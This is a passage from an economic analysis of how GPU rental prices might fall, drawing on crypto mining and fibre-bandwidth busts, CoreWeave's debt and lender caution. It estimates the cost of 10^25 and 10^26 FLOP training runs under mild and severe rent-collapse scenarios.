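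Demand for AI computing also differs from demand for mining cards. A cryptocurrency pays out a limited number of coins however many cards are mining, so cheaper cards can't increase miners' total earnings much. Cheaper AI computing can make new uses worthwhile, which would slow the fall in rents.

The table applies the past falls to the late November H100 rent of $3.19.

| Past fall | Size of fall | H100 rent afterwards | Cost of a 10^25 run |
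|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards, January to July 2022 | 57% | $1.37 | $11 million |
| Radeon RX Vega 64, 2018 | 73% | $0.86 | $7.0 million |
| Los Angeles–New York link, 2000 to 2002 | 89% | $0.34 | $2.8 million |
| Inter-city bandwidth, three years to April 2002 | 97% | $0.09, below the cost of electricity | Not sustainable |

### What could hold rents up

Long contracts keep many chips off the market. The neocloud CoreWeave (2026) reported that, as of 30 September, customers had committed to pay it $132.5 billion in the future. Those customers owe the agreed price even if market rents halve, and CoreWeave has no reason to offer the same chips to anyone else. But some agreements are easier to leave. Sen reports that Musk has said SpaceX's contracts to rent out computing are relatively short and that either side can end them. Waters reports that Lambda, another neocloud, describes its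 largest agreement with Nvidia, worth about $34.9 billion, in similar terms.

The largest owners can also use spare chips themselves. AI developers use most of their research computing for experiments rather than final training runs, and they could run more experiments if their customers needed fewer chips. An owner with a profitable business elsewhere can do this for a long time, but a neocloud with interest to pay needs rental income.

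A shortage of power limits how many chips can come onto the market. In November 2026, only one of 45 local and state ballot measures on data centres had the result the industry wanted, according to Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026). An owner who can't get more electricity has a reason to replace H100s with newer chips that do more work with the same power. The owner would then stop renting out the H100s well before rents fell to 16 cents, though the chips might go to another site rather than to scrap.

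It is less certain that cheap computing would create enough demand to stop a fall in rents. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, points to sharply rising use of AI models since the spring, according to Asianet Newsable, but the data come from one service and cover only part of the market. Fibre is a discouraging precedent, because Odlyzko found that internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year even where there was plenty of capacity, so low prices did not produce the explosion in demand that builders had expected. YouTube and similar services eventually filled much of the fibre, but only after many of its first owners had gone bankrupt.

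Rents have also recovered from sizeable drops before. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that H100 and B200 rents both fell about 23% in early 2026, and that H200 rents later fell by about a quarter, before rising again. In November 2026, SpaceX cut its quotes for small Blackwell clusters by 20 to 35%, according to Sen, but broader measures of Blackwell rents fell by only 7 to 10%. These falls could also be temporary.

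### Debt and distressed sales

The main argument for a deeper fall is that many neoclouds bought their chips with borrowed money. According to Waters, CoreWeave's debt rose from $21.4 billion to about $46.8 billion in the nine months to the end of September 2026. In the third quarter it paid $846 million in net interest on revenue of $3.66 billion and lost $709 million. Freedom Bunker reports that the company expects interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter.

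On these figures, the company isn't close to missing its interest payments. Its adjusted EBITDA, roughly operating profit before depreciation, was $2.26 billion. If its other costs stayed the same, revenue could fall by almost 40% before that profit no longer covered the interest. But CoreWeave must also repay the loans. By late November, the price of insuring its debt implied a 68% chance of default within five years, according to a model that Waters cites.

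A default would not necessarily put many chips on the market. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examined seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found that the money from each customer deal first repays the loan for that deal. As long as the customer keeps paying, the lender would probably rather keep the servers running than sell them. However, between 43% and 62% of the principal due in 2027 is outside these agreements. The analysis also found that one loan's repayment schedule stays the same even if the customer contract weakens, so a neocloud in that position would have to find the money elsewhere.

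If a customer did stop paying, the lender might recover much less than the hardware's book value. *Depreciation* gives the example of a borrower who defaults after a year, six months before Nvidia releases a better chip. On a five-year schedule, the hardware's book value would still be 80% of its purchase price, but a buyer might offer only 20%. The 20% is a guess, made before rents rose in 2026, but lenders do seem to have become more cautious. According to Waters, they would lend 80% of a chip's value in the summer of 2026 and only 50 to 60% by late November.

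A company that bought an H100 cluster at 20% of the price assumed earlier would pay about $10,500 per chip, including the server and network. Over a three-year life, each chip would cost about $1.01 per hour of use, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost $8.2 million. At 10% of the earlier price, as in Beckert's fibre example, the run would cost $6.1 million. On GB300s, at the speed assumed for a B200, it would cost $4.8 million with chips at 20% of the earlier price and $3.7 million at 10%. Even nearly free chips would not bring the run down to $1 million, because the buyer would still have to pay for power, staff and a building.

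The lenders' caution also reduces the future supply of chips. A neocloud that can borrow 55% of a chip's price must find more than twice as much cash as one that can borrow 80%, so it will order fewer chips. Waters reports that Nvidia has cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on the neoclouds finding finance. In the short term, a credit squeeze pushes indebted owners to rent out every chip they have, but after a year or two fewer new chips would be competing with theirs.

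A bankrupt owner's chips may also be hard to use for a large run. There is no precedent yet for lenders selling a big AI cluster. If they wanted cash quickly, they might split it among many buyers, since few could afford tens of thousands of chips at once. That would lower the price of small groups of servers but break up the network that a 10^26 run needs.

### Newer chips and resold capacity

Newer chips can push down the rent of older ones even if no owner is in financial trouble. If Nvidia's projection for Rubin is right, a 10^25 run takes 0.9 million Rubin-hours, which would cost about $10 million at the advertised $11 an hour. H100s would match that cost only if they rented for $1.22 an hour, almost exactly the break-even rent for a $10 million run. So far Rubin chips are scarce, and companies that run finished models are willing to pay more than $1.22 for H100s. A surplus of Rubin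 chips after 2027 would make those higher rents much harder to sustain.

The other source of cheap capacity is customers who have rented more than they need. During the fibre boom, carriers swapped capacity and later put what they didn't want back on the market, often below the going price. AI companies are similarly starting to resell capacity they have committed to rent, and neoclouds are losing some of their biggest customers. Microsoft is renting from fewer neoclouds and building more of its own capacity, according to a CNBC report that Waters cites.

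Spot prices suggest some slack already. CoreWeave listed spare H100s in North America at about $2.46 an hour in late November, compared with $6.16 on demand, and Microsoft listed them at $2.27, compared with $12.29. Waters argues that sellers keep posted prices high because lenders use them to value the chips, and that they discount out of sight. The large gap between spot and on-demand prices fits this argument, but spot capacity has always been cheaper because the provider can take it back at short notice. Ornn's transaction price for the H100 had fallen only 4.2% in a month.

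### A mild and a severe bust

In the mild scenario, rents halve during 2027. Graphics card prices fell somewhat more than that in the first half of 2022. H100 contract prices fell almost as much, by 43%, between 2023 and 2025, but considerably more slowly. In the severe scenario, rents fall 89% by the end of 2028, the same percentage as the fall in the price of the Los Angeles–New York link. The last column shows the limit, where owners charge only their operating expenses.

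| | Mild: rents halve | Severe: rents fall 89% | Operating expenses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 rent per hour | $1.60 | $0.34 | $0.16 |
| B200 rent per hour | $4.10 | $0.88 | $0.24 |
| 10^25 run on H100s | $13 million | $2.8 million | $1.3 million |
| 10^25 run on B200s | $15 million | $3.2 million | $0.9 million |
| 10^26 run on H100s | $130 million | $28 million | $13 million |
| 10^26 run on B200s | $150 million | $32 million | $9 million |

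In the mild scenario, a 10^25 FLOP run in BF16 still costs just over $10 million. Training in FP8 takes 5.1 to 6.2 million H100-hours, which would cost $8 million to $10 million at $1.60 an hour. A capable team could therefore complete the run for under $10 million in 2027, more than a year before the date projected from hardware trends. Renting the chips for only the three months of the run would also be easier, because owners with idle servers would struggle to insist on a one-year contract.

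In the severe scenario, the 10^25 run costs far less than $10 million but at least $1 million. This scenario seems much less likely than the mild one, because AI companies' demand would have to shrink or stall while Nvidia kept delivering chips in large numbers. It would also be hard to sustain, because an H100 rent of 34 cents covers the operating expenses but not the building, so owners would start retiring H100s as their leases ended.

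The cost estimates for the 10^26 run apply only if a developer could still find a large enough cluster. In the mild scenario the developer probably could, but the run would cost more than $100 million unless the developer trained in FP8. In the severe scenario the run would cost about $30 million, if lenders hadn't already split up the biggest clusters and sold the pieces.
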